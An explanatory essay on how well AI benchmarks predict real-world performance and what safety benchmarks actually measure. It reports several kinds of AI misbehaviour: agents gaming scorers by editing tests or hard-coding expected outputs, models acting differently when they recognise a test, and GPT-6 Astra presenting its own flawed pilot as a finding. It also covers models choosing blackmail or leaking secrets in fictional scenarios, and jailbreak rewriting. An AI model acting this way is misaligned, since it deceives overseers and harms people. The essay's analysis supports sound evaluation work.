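Age and size had the most consistent links with saturation. About 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend in the saturation index with age was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index uses the number of questions to calculate the standard error. Benchmarks compiled by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of similar age.

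Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference. Akhtar and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on secrecy, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large benefit. Secrecy also wouldn't stop models from getting better at the task. A benchmark that saturates because all the models can do the task nearly perfectly has served its purpose.

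Saturation can also mislead. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty tests caused many of the remaining failures. Makers who respond to saturation by adding harder questions can introduce similar errors, because the answers to those questions are the hardest to check. Adding more questions of the same difficulty is safer and can separate models that are close together, but not models that already answer almost everything correctly.

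### Models that recognise a test or exploit the scorer

Some models can tell that a task is probably a test. While solving one of the nearly impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "hidden tests will check new behavior". This is harmless, since programmers also expect tests to check their work. Recognizing a test matters more when a benchmark measures how a model tends to behave, because a model that acts differently in tests will get a score that doesn't apply to ordinary use.

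Some agents also exploit flaws in the scorer. An agent might change the tests, write a program that gives correct results only for the inputs it expects in the tests, or find the solution online. The scorer then records a success, although the agent hasn't done the task. Better models may be better at finding such shortcuts, so scores can rise partly because agents use them more often.

Testers can make a test harder to recognise by basing it on real requests, but they need permission to use those requests and have to remove private information. They can block some shortcuts by keeping the tests out of the agent's reach, as Terminal-Bench does with its second container. Someone has to read what the agent did to find other shortcuts, and an agent can take hundreds of steps on one task. A second model can do most of the reading at lower cost, but people still have to check a sample of its judgements.

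## Do scores predict how a model performs in use?

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions, and one model scores 90% on a medical benchmark while another scores 80%. The manager might conclude that the first model is better. A stronger conclusion is that it will answer about nine in ten patients' questions correctly, and a still stronger one is that patients who use it will make better decisions about their health. The best defence of benchmarks is that models keep the same ranking in use, even if their accuracy differs from their benchmark scores.

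### The case for trusting rankings

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* argues that they succeeded because they are surprisingly good at ranking models, even though they are bad at measuring how good each one is.

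The main evidence comes from ImageNet. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network beat every other program at classifying its photographs, and researchers spent years adjusting their models to do better on the same test images. Many people suspected that the models had become good at those images and little else. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting new test photographs with the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. For *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset as large as ImageNet but with very different contents. They trained the best-known network designs on it and got the same ranking as on ImageNet.

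A little mathematics shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's score on the new test depends only on its score on the old one,

$$s_{\text{new}} = f(s_{\text{old}}),$$

and $f$ is the same increasing function for every model. Then $f$ can lower all the scores a great deal without changing the order of any two models. For the ImageNet models, $f$ was close to a straight line. The argument fails when something else about a model, besides its old score, affects how it does on the new test.

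Models can also differ in how well their training prepares them for a particular benchmark. The ImageNet models all learned from the same training photographs, whereas each developer of a language model chooses its own training data. One developer may include thousands of school word problems and another hardly any. The first model can then gain an advantage on GSM8K even if no GSM8K questions leaked into its training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) gave older and newer models the same additional training on relevant tasks before testing them. This removed much of the newer models' apparent advantage on MMLU and GSM8K over older models trained with similar computing power.

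Hardt and colleagues therefore propose giving every model the same practice before each test. In a study of 61 models and 24 benchmarks, this made the rankings on different benchmarks agree much more closely. The approach suits researchers who want to know which training method is best, but it is less useful to the clinic, which will use the model as the developer sells it. Outsiders also often can't retrain the leading models.

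Combining many tasks causes another problem, because models that are good at different things have no single ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare such a benchmark to an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. They found that irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model, could alter the ranking more easily when the tasks were more varied.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an overall score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A software company that chose between them by overall score would have picked the model that did worse on software engineering benchmarks.

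### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also compared models on tasks from its employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. The round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

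Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

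A November round tested newer versions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied at the top of the capabilities index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had reported a record 174 on that index for Fable 5.2.

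This is a less direct challenge to Hardt than it seems, because an index on which two models tie doesn't predict which will do better elsewhere. The result does suggest that the index misses something that matters at Epoch. But chance could also explain a good part of the gap. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an invented but plausible figure. On a set of 11 tasks, the number in the October round, the standard error of the average difference would be

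$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{11}} \approx 7.5 \text{ points}.$$

With so few tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 17 points (2.2 standard errors), so a gap of 17 points would only just be distinguishable from zero. Giving each model a single attempt makes the result depend more on luck. All the tasks come from one small research organisation, so a law firm might see a different gap.

Another test of professional work reversed the order. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields where it expects the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they judged it bad at software engineering.

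The evidence supports using benchmarks to tell a strong model from a much weaker one, especially when the two had similar training. It gives little support for choosing between the two or three leading models by their overall scores. For that choice, a buyer needs results on the kind of work the model will do, from enough tasks to rule out luck.

### Why 65% of the requirements is not 65% of the work

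The Epoch results also show how hard it is to predict a model's performance in use from its score. Suppose a report has to meet ten requirements, and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all ten is $0.65^{10}$, or about 1.3%. At 82%, the score implied for Fable 5.2, the chance is only about 14%. Real requirements are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the assignment will fail several together, but the example shows how a model can have a fairly high average score and complete almost no reports.

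Some requirements are also much easier to meet than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. A model could earn most of the marks for a research plan even if a person still had to do most of the difficult work.

Epoch's choice of tasks has the opposite effect. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If it keeps dropping tasks that models have mastered, the scores will increasingly understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

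### Would maintainers accept the code?

Software provides a more precise test of how much a score overstates success. Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, decide whether to merge proposed changes, called pull requests, into its main code. SWE-bench Verified replaces their decision with automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines what happens when maintainers decide instead.

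METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one, and gave a reason for each change they would not merge.

Maintainers can disagree, and a project's standards can change, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human-written changes, which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is

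$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%.$$

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the share that passed the tests (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a developer could fix fairly easily, but others broke different parts of the program or did not solve the reported problem.

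METR also expressed the results as time horizons. It fitted a curve to each model's success on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a person, and found the length at which the model would succeed half the time.

| Model | Automated tests decide | Maintainers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
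| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with both scorers, but GPT-5 fell from second place to joint last. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The times are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length and METR had to extrapolate, but here too the ranking depended on the scorer.

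METR's estimates are too uncertain to show whether the gap is growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The study's design affects the size of the gap. METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. But the models couldn't respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would, so some of the rejected changes might have needed only one more round of revision. METR therefore doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

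METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the automated tests. It checked 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. Those changes were not a random sample, however, and OpenAI found many more faulty tests when it audited the benchmark. If the tests rejected more valid fixes than METR's check suggests, the true gap is somewhat smaller, but it is unlikely to disappear because maintainers rejected so many of the changes that passed.

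The newest model in the study came out in 2025, so the 24-point gap is not a reliable correction for a current model's score. The gap also varied across the three projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, so no single correction would have worked for all of them.

### Two tests of professional work, two very different levels

The choice of work can affect results even more than the choice of scorer. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety, tests agents on real freelance projects in fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

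The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the increase may come from improvements the testers made to the software around the models.

These rates are far below the 71% that OpenAI reported on GDPval for GPT-5.2, an older model than GPT-5.5. Both figures can be right, because GDPval tasks mostly involve producing office documents, while many of the freelance projects involve sound, video or three-dimensional designs. An employer who used either percentage to predict performance on a different kind of work could be wrong by a factor of ten.

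A benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will succeed in a particular job. A forecast based on the score is credible when the tasks are sampled from that job and the people who would accept or reject the work grade the results.

### When people use the model

Patients decide which symptoms to mention to a chatbot, rather than sending it a tidy exam question, and then decide whether to believe the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what difference this makes in a randomised trial led from Oxford by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

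The trial had 1,298 participants in the UK. Each read about a person with a medical problem and had to name conditions that might explain it and choose what to do next, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or any source they liked, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

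| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using any of the three models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better on either question than those who used a source of their choice. The medical knowledge was in the models, but most of it did not reach the participants' final answers.

Participants often left out important details, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of conversations. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers, perhaps because the models had also made incorrect ones. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words and received opposite advice.

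Better medical knowledge would not fix much of this, since the models already had nearly all the knowledge the scenarios required. A model that asked good questions and gave one clear recommendation might help a great deal. Bean and colleagues found that neither scores on medical exam questions nor results with simulated patients predicted the results with real people. The finding about simulated patients matters because simulation is the cheapest way to add dialogue to a benchmark.

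Random assignment makes the trial strong evidence about the three models it tested, but it is weaker evidence about real patients, who feel their own symptoms and have more reason to read the answer carefully. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing details. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much of the gap remains.

A randomised trial of software developers found a similar mismatch. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR thinks the maintainers' reviews make the slowdown slightly less surprising. Developers may have spent a lot of time repairing code that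 would have passed a benchmark's tests. The tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is a poor guide to how today's agents affect developers' speed.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluators should measure such effects directly. They define the utility of an AI system as the change in what a person can do,

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}},$$

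where $C$ is a set of measurements, such as the quality of someone's decisions and how much they remember. The result depends on when the measurement takes place. Imagine a student who solves 50% of a set of problems alone, 80% with a chatbot and, a month later, 45% alone. The chatbot raised the student's performance by 30 points while it was available, but the student's own ability fell by 5. A benchmark score for the chatbot contains neither number.

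Mondal and Bhardwaj support their argument with 28 examples from education, medicine, law and software in which good test results did not lead to good outcomes. The examples show that this can happen in many fields, but a collection of known failures can't show how often. Some don't involve generative AI. One of these is a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which missed 67% of sepsis cases despite good results in its developer's own tests.

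The two randomised trials are better evidence, and in both a capable model failed to help its users. Two trials with old models don't establish that this is usual, but they show that the clinic's manager can't infer from a score of 90% that the chatbot will lead to better decisions. To find out, the manager would need to compare patients who use the chatbot with patients who don't.

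## What do safety benchmarks measure?

The clinic's manager would also want to know how often the chatbot gives dangerous answers. Developers usually answer such questions with results from safety benchmarks, which are meant to measure how readily a model behaves harmfully. But most of these tests can't show whether a reply causes harm, because nobody acts on the replies. A typical benchmark counts how often a judge objects to a model's replies to a list of troubling requests, so the result depends on who wrote the list and what the judge objects to.

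### How a safety benchmark comes together

Benchmark makers first choose categories of harm, such as fraud, malware and harassment. They write or collect requests in each category that a model should refuse, and sometimes add a jailbreak, which is wording meant to make the model ignore its rules. A judge, usually a second language model with written instructions, then marks each reply as safe or unsafe. If it marks 20 of 400 replies as unsafe, the tested model has an unsafe rate of 5%. *HarmMetric Eval*, a 2025 comparison of judges, explains that some judges look only for unsafe content, while newer ones also consider whether the reply is relevant and useful to the requester.

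The categories often come from AI companies' usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five popular benchmarks that all took their categories from such policies. Other benchmarks combine company policies with public documents. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) describes a benchmark whose makers consulted Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the EU's AI Act, United Nations drug conventions and Chinese standards.

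When a safety benchmark is built from AI companies' usage policies, the companies whose models are being tested help to define harm. This is useful because a usage policy is a public commitment, and the benchmark can check whether the model keeps to it. But companies write these policies mainly to control what customers do. A rule against fraud, for example, doesn't cover a chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking all night, and a benchmark built from such rules may have no category for that.

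Basing a benchmark on a company policy is still better than stating no source. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38% explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, external regulations or societal standards.

### What 210 benchmarks have in common

The same review shows how narrow most safety tests are.

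| What the benchmark does | Number | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only known risks that its makers defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges instead of conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

Of the 40 benchmarks that go beyond predefined risks, 33 search for new forms of a familiar danger, for example by automatically rewriting a request until a version gets past the model's defences. Five treat well-known technical problems, such as a model failing on data unlike its training data, as safety risks. Only two look for dangers that nobody had anticipated.

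The 81% figure alone is weak evidence of a flaw, because anyone who writes a test has to decide what to test for. That choice becomes a problem when people treat the score as a measure of safety in general. A model could refuse every request for a poison recipe in a benchmark and still cause harm in a way that no test item covers. Thirty-four percent of the benchmarks include a warning about such gaps.

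The lack of severity grades is harder to defend. Suppose two models each fail 2 of 100 requests, one by writing insulting jokes and the other by giving working instructions for a bomb. Both have an unsafe rate of 2%. Of the 36 benchmarks that do grade severity, Yu and colleagues found only 14 with a principled reason for their scale, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other scales were based on their makers' judgement or a language model's labels, or had no stated reason.

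*Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the severity of the possible harm from 1 to 7, and separately rates how likely the particular user is to suffer it. For example, advice to take on a large debt gets the highest likelihood rating if the user has no income. Tests of agents rarely make such distinctions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 of them and found that few give more weight to worse outcomes.

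Yu and colleagues' survey reports that 94% of the benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer. This includes uncertainty about the judge, about how the model's behaviour varies between runs, and about the choice of test data. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure as the share of benchmarks that disclosed uncertainty about the labels on their items. The survey's description doesn't support that narrower claim, so the 94% isn't evidence of how often people disagree about what is harmful.

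### The same replies, from 12% unsafe to 97%

Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the scorer. They took the prompts from all five benchmarks, collected one reply to each prompt from 13 open models, and had all five scorers mark every reply. The table shows the results for the prompts from ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer taken from | Judge model | What makes a reply unsafe | Rated unsafe |
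|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | It gives some kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o mini | It doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o mini | It raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | It scores at least 4 out of 5 for breaking a policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3 70B | It contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

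The replies were identical in every row, so the whole difference comes from the scorer. A developer could report 12% or 45% for the same behaviour without falsifying anything. The 97% is the least informative of the five figures, because a scorer that flags nearly every reply can't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. That scorer gave similarly high rates on the other benchmarks' prompts, which rules out the ForbiddenQuestions prompts as the main cause of the high figure.

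A scorer's strictness also depends on the prompts. StrongREJECT's scorer gave an average of 21% on StrongREJECT's prompts, and JailbreakBench's scorer gave 20% on JailbreakBench's. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, StrongREJECT's scorer flagged replies almost four times as often as JailbreakBench's did. One possible reason is that some of these prompts concern subjects such as financial advice or political campaigning, where a specific and convincing reply may contain nothing dangerous.

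Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. This pattern held for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The scorers disagreed most about HarmEval's prompts, which a program had selected for toxic language. They agreed more on prompts that asked for specific information, probably because it is easier to tell whether a reply contains that information.

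### Which models looked safer

The choice of benchmark also changed the ranking. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest) under each combination of prompts and scorer, leaving out the scorer that flagged almost everything. But Google's Gemma 2 always ranked between 11th and 13th, and two models altered to stop them refusing requests always ranked between 1st and 4th.

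The middle of the ranking was much less stable. A model adapted for finance moved across nine positions, and another finance model and a medical one each moved across six. A hospital choosing a specialised medical model could therefore find it ranked quite differently on two benchmarks with the same stated purpose.

The benchmarks' results differed more for some kinds of harm than for others. Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied Campbell and Fiske's test, under which a benchmark's fraud scores, for example, should agree more with another benchmark's fraud scores than with its own scores for other harms. The table gives the average correlations between model rankings.

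| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Economic harm | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
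| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The first four categories pass the test, but by margins of less than 0.03, which mean little with 13 models. The last three fail by a wide margin. The benchmarks probably measure different things under the label "privacy". Random noise alone is a less likely explanation for the privacy result, because the privacy rankings agreed fairly well with other rankings from the same benchmark.

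The individual disagreements support this explanation. For a prompt about how people can use surveillance cameras to obtain private information, some scorers objected to any substantial explanation, while others objected only to practical steps. A model that refused a request and then explained why could also fail under the broadest rules.

All 13 models were open, and most were small or specialised, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial systems. A sample this small can also produce patterns that disappear in a larger one. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety tests with seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. The crossed study's evidence about scorers is stronger than its evidence about particular models or categories,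 because every scorer marked the same large set of replies.

### When judges disagree

Language models used as safety judges can reach different verdicts even when they follow the same instructions. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to assess requests and replies using the same rules. The judges largely agreed on requests about violence and crime, and none called more than 8% of them safe. On requests for regulated advice, such as financial advice, or automated decisions, the share called safe ranged from 13% to 81% across judges.

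The judges also disagreed about the replies to this second group. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of them as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. GPT-4o mini gave the same safety verdict every time, in all six languages of the study, but a judge could be that consistent without reading the replies. GPT-4o mini had also written all the replies, so it was assessing its own work.

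Averages can hide much of this disagreement. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automated judges and found that agreement between pairs ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Over many replies, however, the judges showed broadly the same trends. An unreliable judge may therefore be good enough to show that one group of models is less safe than another, even if nobody should trust its verdict on a single reply.

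### When people disagree

Human raters don't settle every case either. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). They disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper part of the range. One such prompt asked which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm. A nurse might need this information, but someone at risk of self-harm might also ask for it.

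Some of the disagreement was related to the raters' backgrounds. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, women also gave higher average harm ratings than men.

The raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in the *PluriHarms* ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained about 27%. Recruiting a more varied group of raters would therefore change some labels, but the choice of prompts probably matters more. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so raters would disagree less on a benchmark of obvious requests for bombs and malware.

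Most benchmarks handle disagreement among annotators by taking a majority vote or dropping the disputed items. Both methods produce a cleaner answer key, but dropping items leaves only the easy cases, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model handles difficult ones.

### What benchmark developers say

Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks and who disagreed about how to handle conflicting judgments. One worked on mental health and found that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. He organised group discussions, training sessions and several rounds of labeling to bring the experts closer to agreement. Another considered the disagreement part of the subject, since stereotypes differ around the world, and wanted benchmarks to include the full range of views.

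Both approaches can be right, depending on the question. Discussion will improve the label if two psychiatrists disagree because one overlooked a sign of suicide risk. But if two people disagree about whether a political joke is acceptable, the label they settle on after discussion may only reflect the view of the more persistent person.

The developers who worked in industry used internal tests, not published benchmarks, to decide whether their own products were safe. These tests drew on users' conversations and complaints, and on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The tests changed as the product and its users changed. One developer thought companies often published safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Several developers didn't know whether anyone was using the benchmarks they had made.

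Five interviews can't show how common the views are, especially since the researchers found participants mainly through their own contacts and social media. But these views agree with what Hardy and colleagues heard from people who choose models for products, many of whom had built their own tests. If this is the usual practice, the public sees the scores that matter least to the decision to release a model.

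### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also rise without any safety work. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study led by the Center for AI Safety, is named after the practice of presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. The researchers combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks into one ability score per model. They then calculated how closely the ranking by ability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model.

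| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | It doesn't favour stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get around its rules | −0.31 |
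| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. A developer could raise its scores on the first three just by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on sycophancy. They also did worse on WMDP, but mainly because knowledge lowers a model's score on that benchmark.

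An improvement still has value when the correlation is strong. A model that repeats fewer myths will mislead fewer people, whatever the reason for the change. The objection is to a company taking credit for safety work when the improvement would have happened anyway. *Safetywashing* adds that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that won't be solved just by making models larger.

Sometimes the choice of metric lets general ability into a safety score. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 60% of the time when it says it is 60% sure. Suppose model A is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and model B is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. A common metric, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. For a perfectly calibrated model with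 constant confidence $c$, it comes to

$$c(1-c)^2 + (1-c)c^2 = c(1-c).$$

Model A gets a Brier score of 0.24 and model B gets 0.09, although they differ only in accuracy. On MMLU, *Safetywashing* found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a metric that measures calibration alone.

### What later studies found

Later evidence supports the warning but complicates it. Across 53 models, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour had more in common with ability tests than with other tests of the same kind. *Safetywashing* had found only weak links between ability and most bias tests. The two results are compatible because the bias tests agreed so little with one another.

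Wang, Han and colleagues used MMLU and GPQA scores to measure the general knowledge of models acting as agents. Models that knew more completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). Among the first 21 models, those that knew more were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, but this link became much weaker, and possibly disappeared, when the researchers expanded the sample to 40. Knowledge was almost unrelated to resistance to jailbreaks among the original models. More knowledgeable models were therefore not consistently safer or more dangerous.

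Lack of ability can also look like safety. AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks by scoring how much of each task they complete. An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models but the second-lowest GPQA score, so it may have looked safe partly because it was less capable.

On another test, a program could get a respectable score without reading anything. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, and therefore

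$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.69.$$

Wang, Han and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower than this. A score that also rewarded recognising harmless records would expose the trick.

### What safety benchmarks do well

These faults matter less when a benchmark is used to find a particular failure. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon, one reply is enough for the developer to start fixing the problem. Yu and colleagues criticise benchmarks but accept that they reveal weaknesses in this way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that, in several agent benchmarks, some agents recognised an action as unsafe and carried it out anyway. This is useful to know because teaching such an agent more about danger probably wouldn't help.

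Benchmarks can also detect large differences between models. In the fictional scenarios, Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. No plausible scoring error would close that gap. In the crossed study, the most extreme models stayed near the ends of the ranking whichever benchmark the researchers used.

Models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge. The sample was only 19 models, and the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation is better evidence that AgentHarm measures this narrow behaviour than that it measures "agent safety" more broadly.

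A fixed benchmark is especially useful for catching regressions, which are faults that an update introduces. Suppose a developer runs the same 400 requests before and after an update, and the number of replies judged unsafe rises from 8 to 30. The judge may be too strict, but it was probably about as strict both times, so the increase is worth investigating. Someone should read the 30 replies, because if the new version writes longer refusals with more explanation, the judge may be marking them unsafe because of their style.

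This use depends on the developer not training the model on the test. A company could train its model to refuse those 400 requests but still answer the same questions in different words. One of the five benchmark developers whom Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed expects this kind of leak and estimates an expiry date for each set of prompts he publishes. He was the only one of the five who regularly updated his benchmark.

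## What would a benchmark need in order to support a claim about safety?

A rise from 8 unsafe replies to 30 is a good reason to delay an update. A fall from 30 to 8 would show that the new version does better on those 400 requests, but not that it is safe enough for a clinic's patients. To support that claim, the developer would have to define "safe enough" and connect the score to that definition.

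### What a complete safety claim contains

The statement "this chatbot is safe" is too vague for any test to confirm or refute. A testable claim has six parts. Here is an invented example for the clinic.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The version released on 1 March, with the clinic's own instructions and filter |
| Use | Answering questions about symptoms, in English |
| Users | The clinic's adult patients |
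| Harm | Advice that would make someone with an emergency wait |
| Rate | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations about symptoms |
| Period | March to August |

The template in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* already includes an amount, a concept, a population and its instances. A safety claim also needs to specify the exact system and the period, because developers update models and people change how they use them. Leaving out a part usually makes the claim broader than the evidence. For example, if the testers worked only with adults, a claim that doesn't specify the users also covers teenagers.

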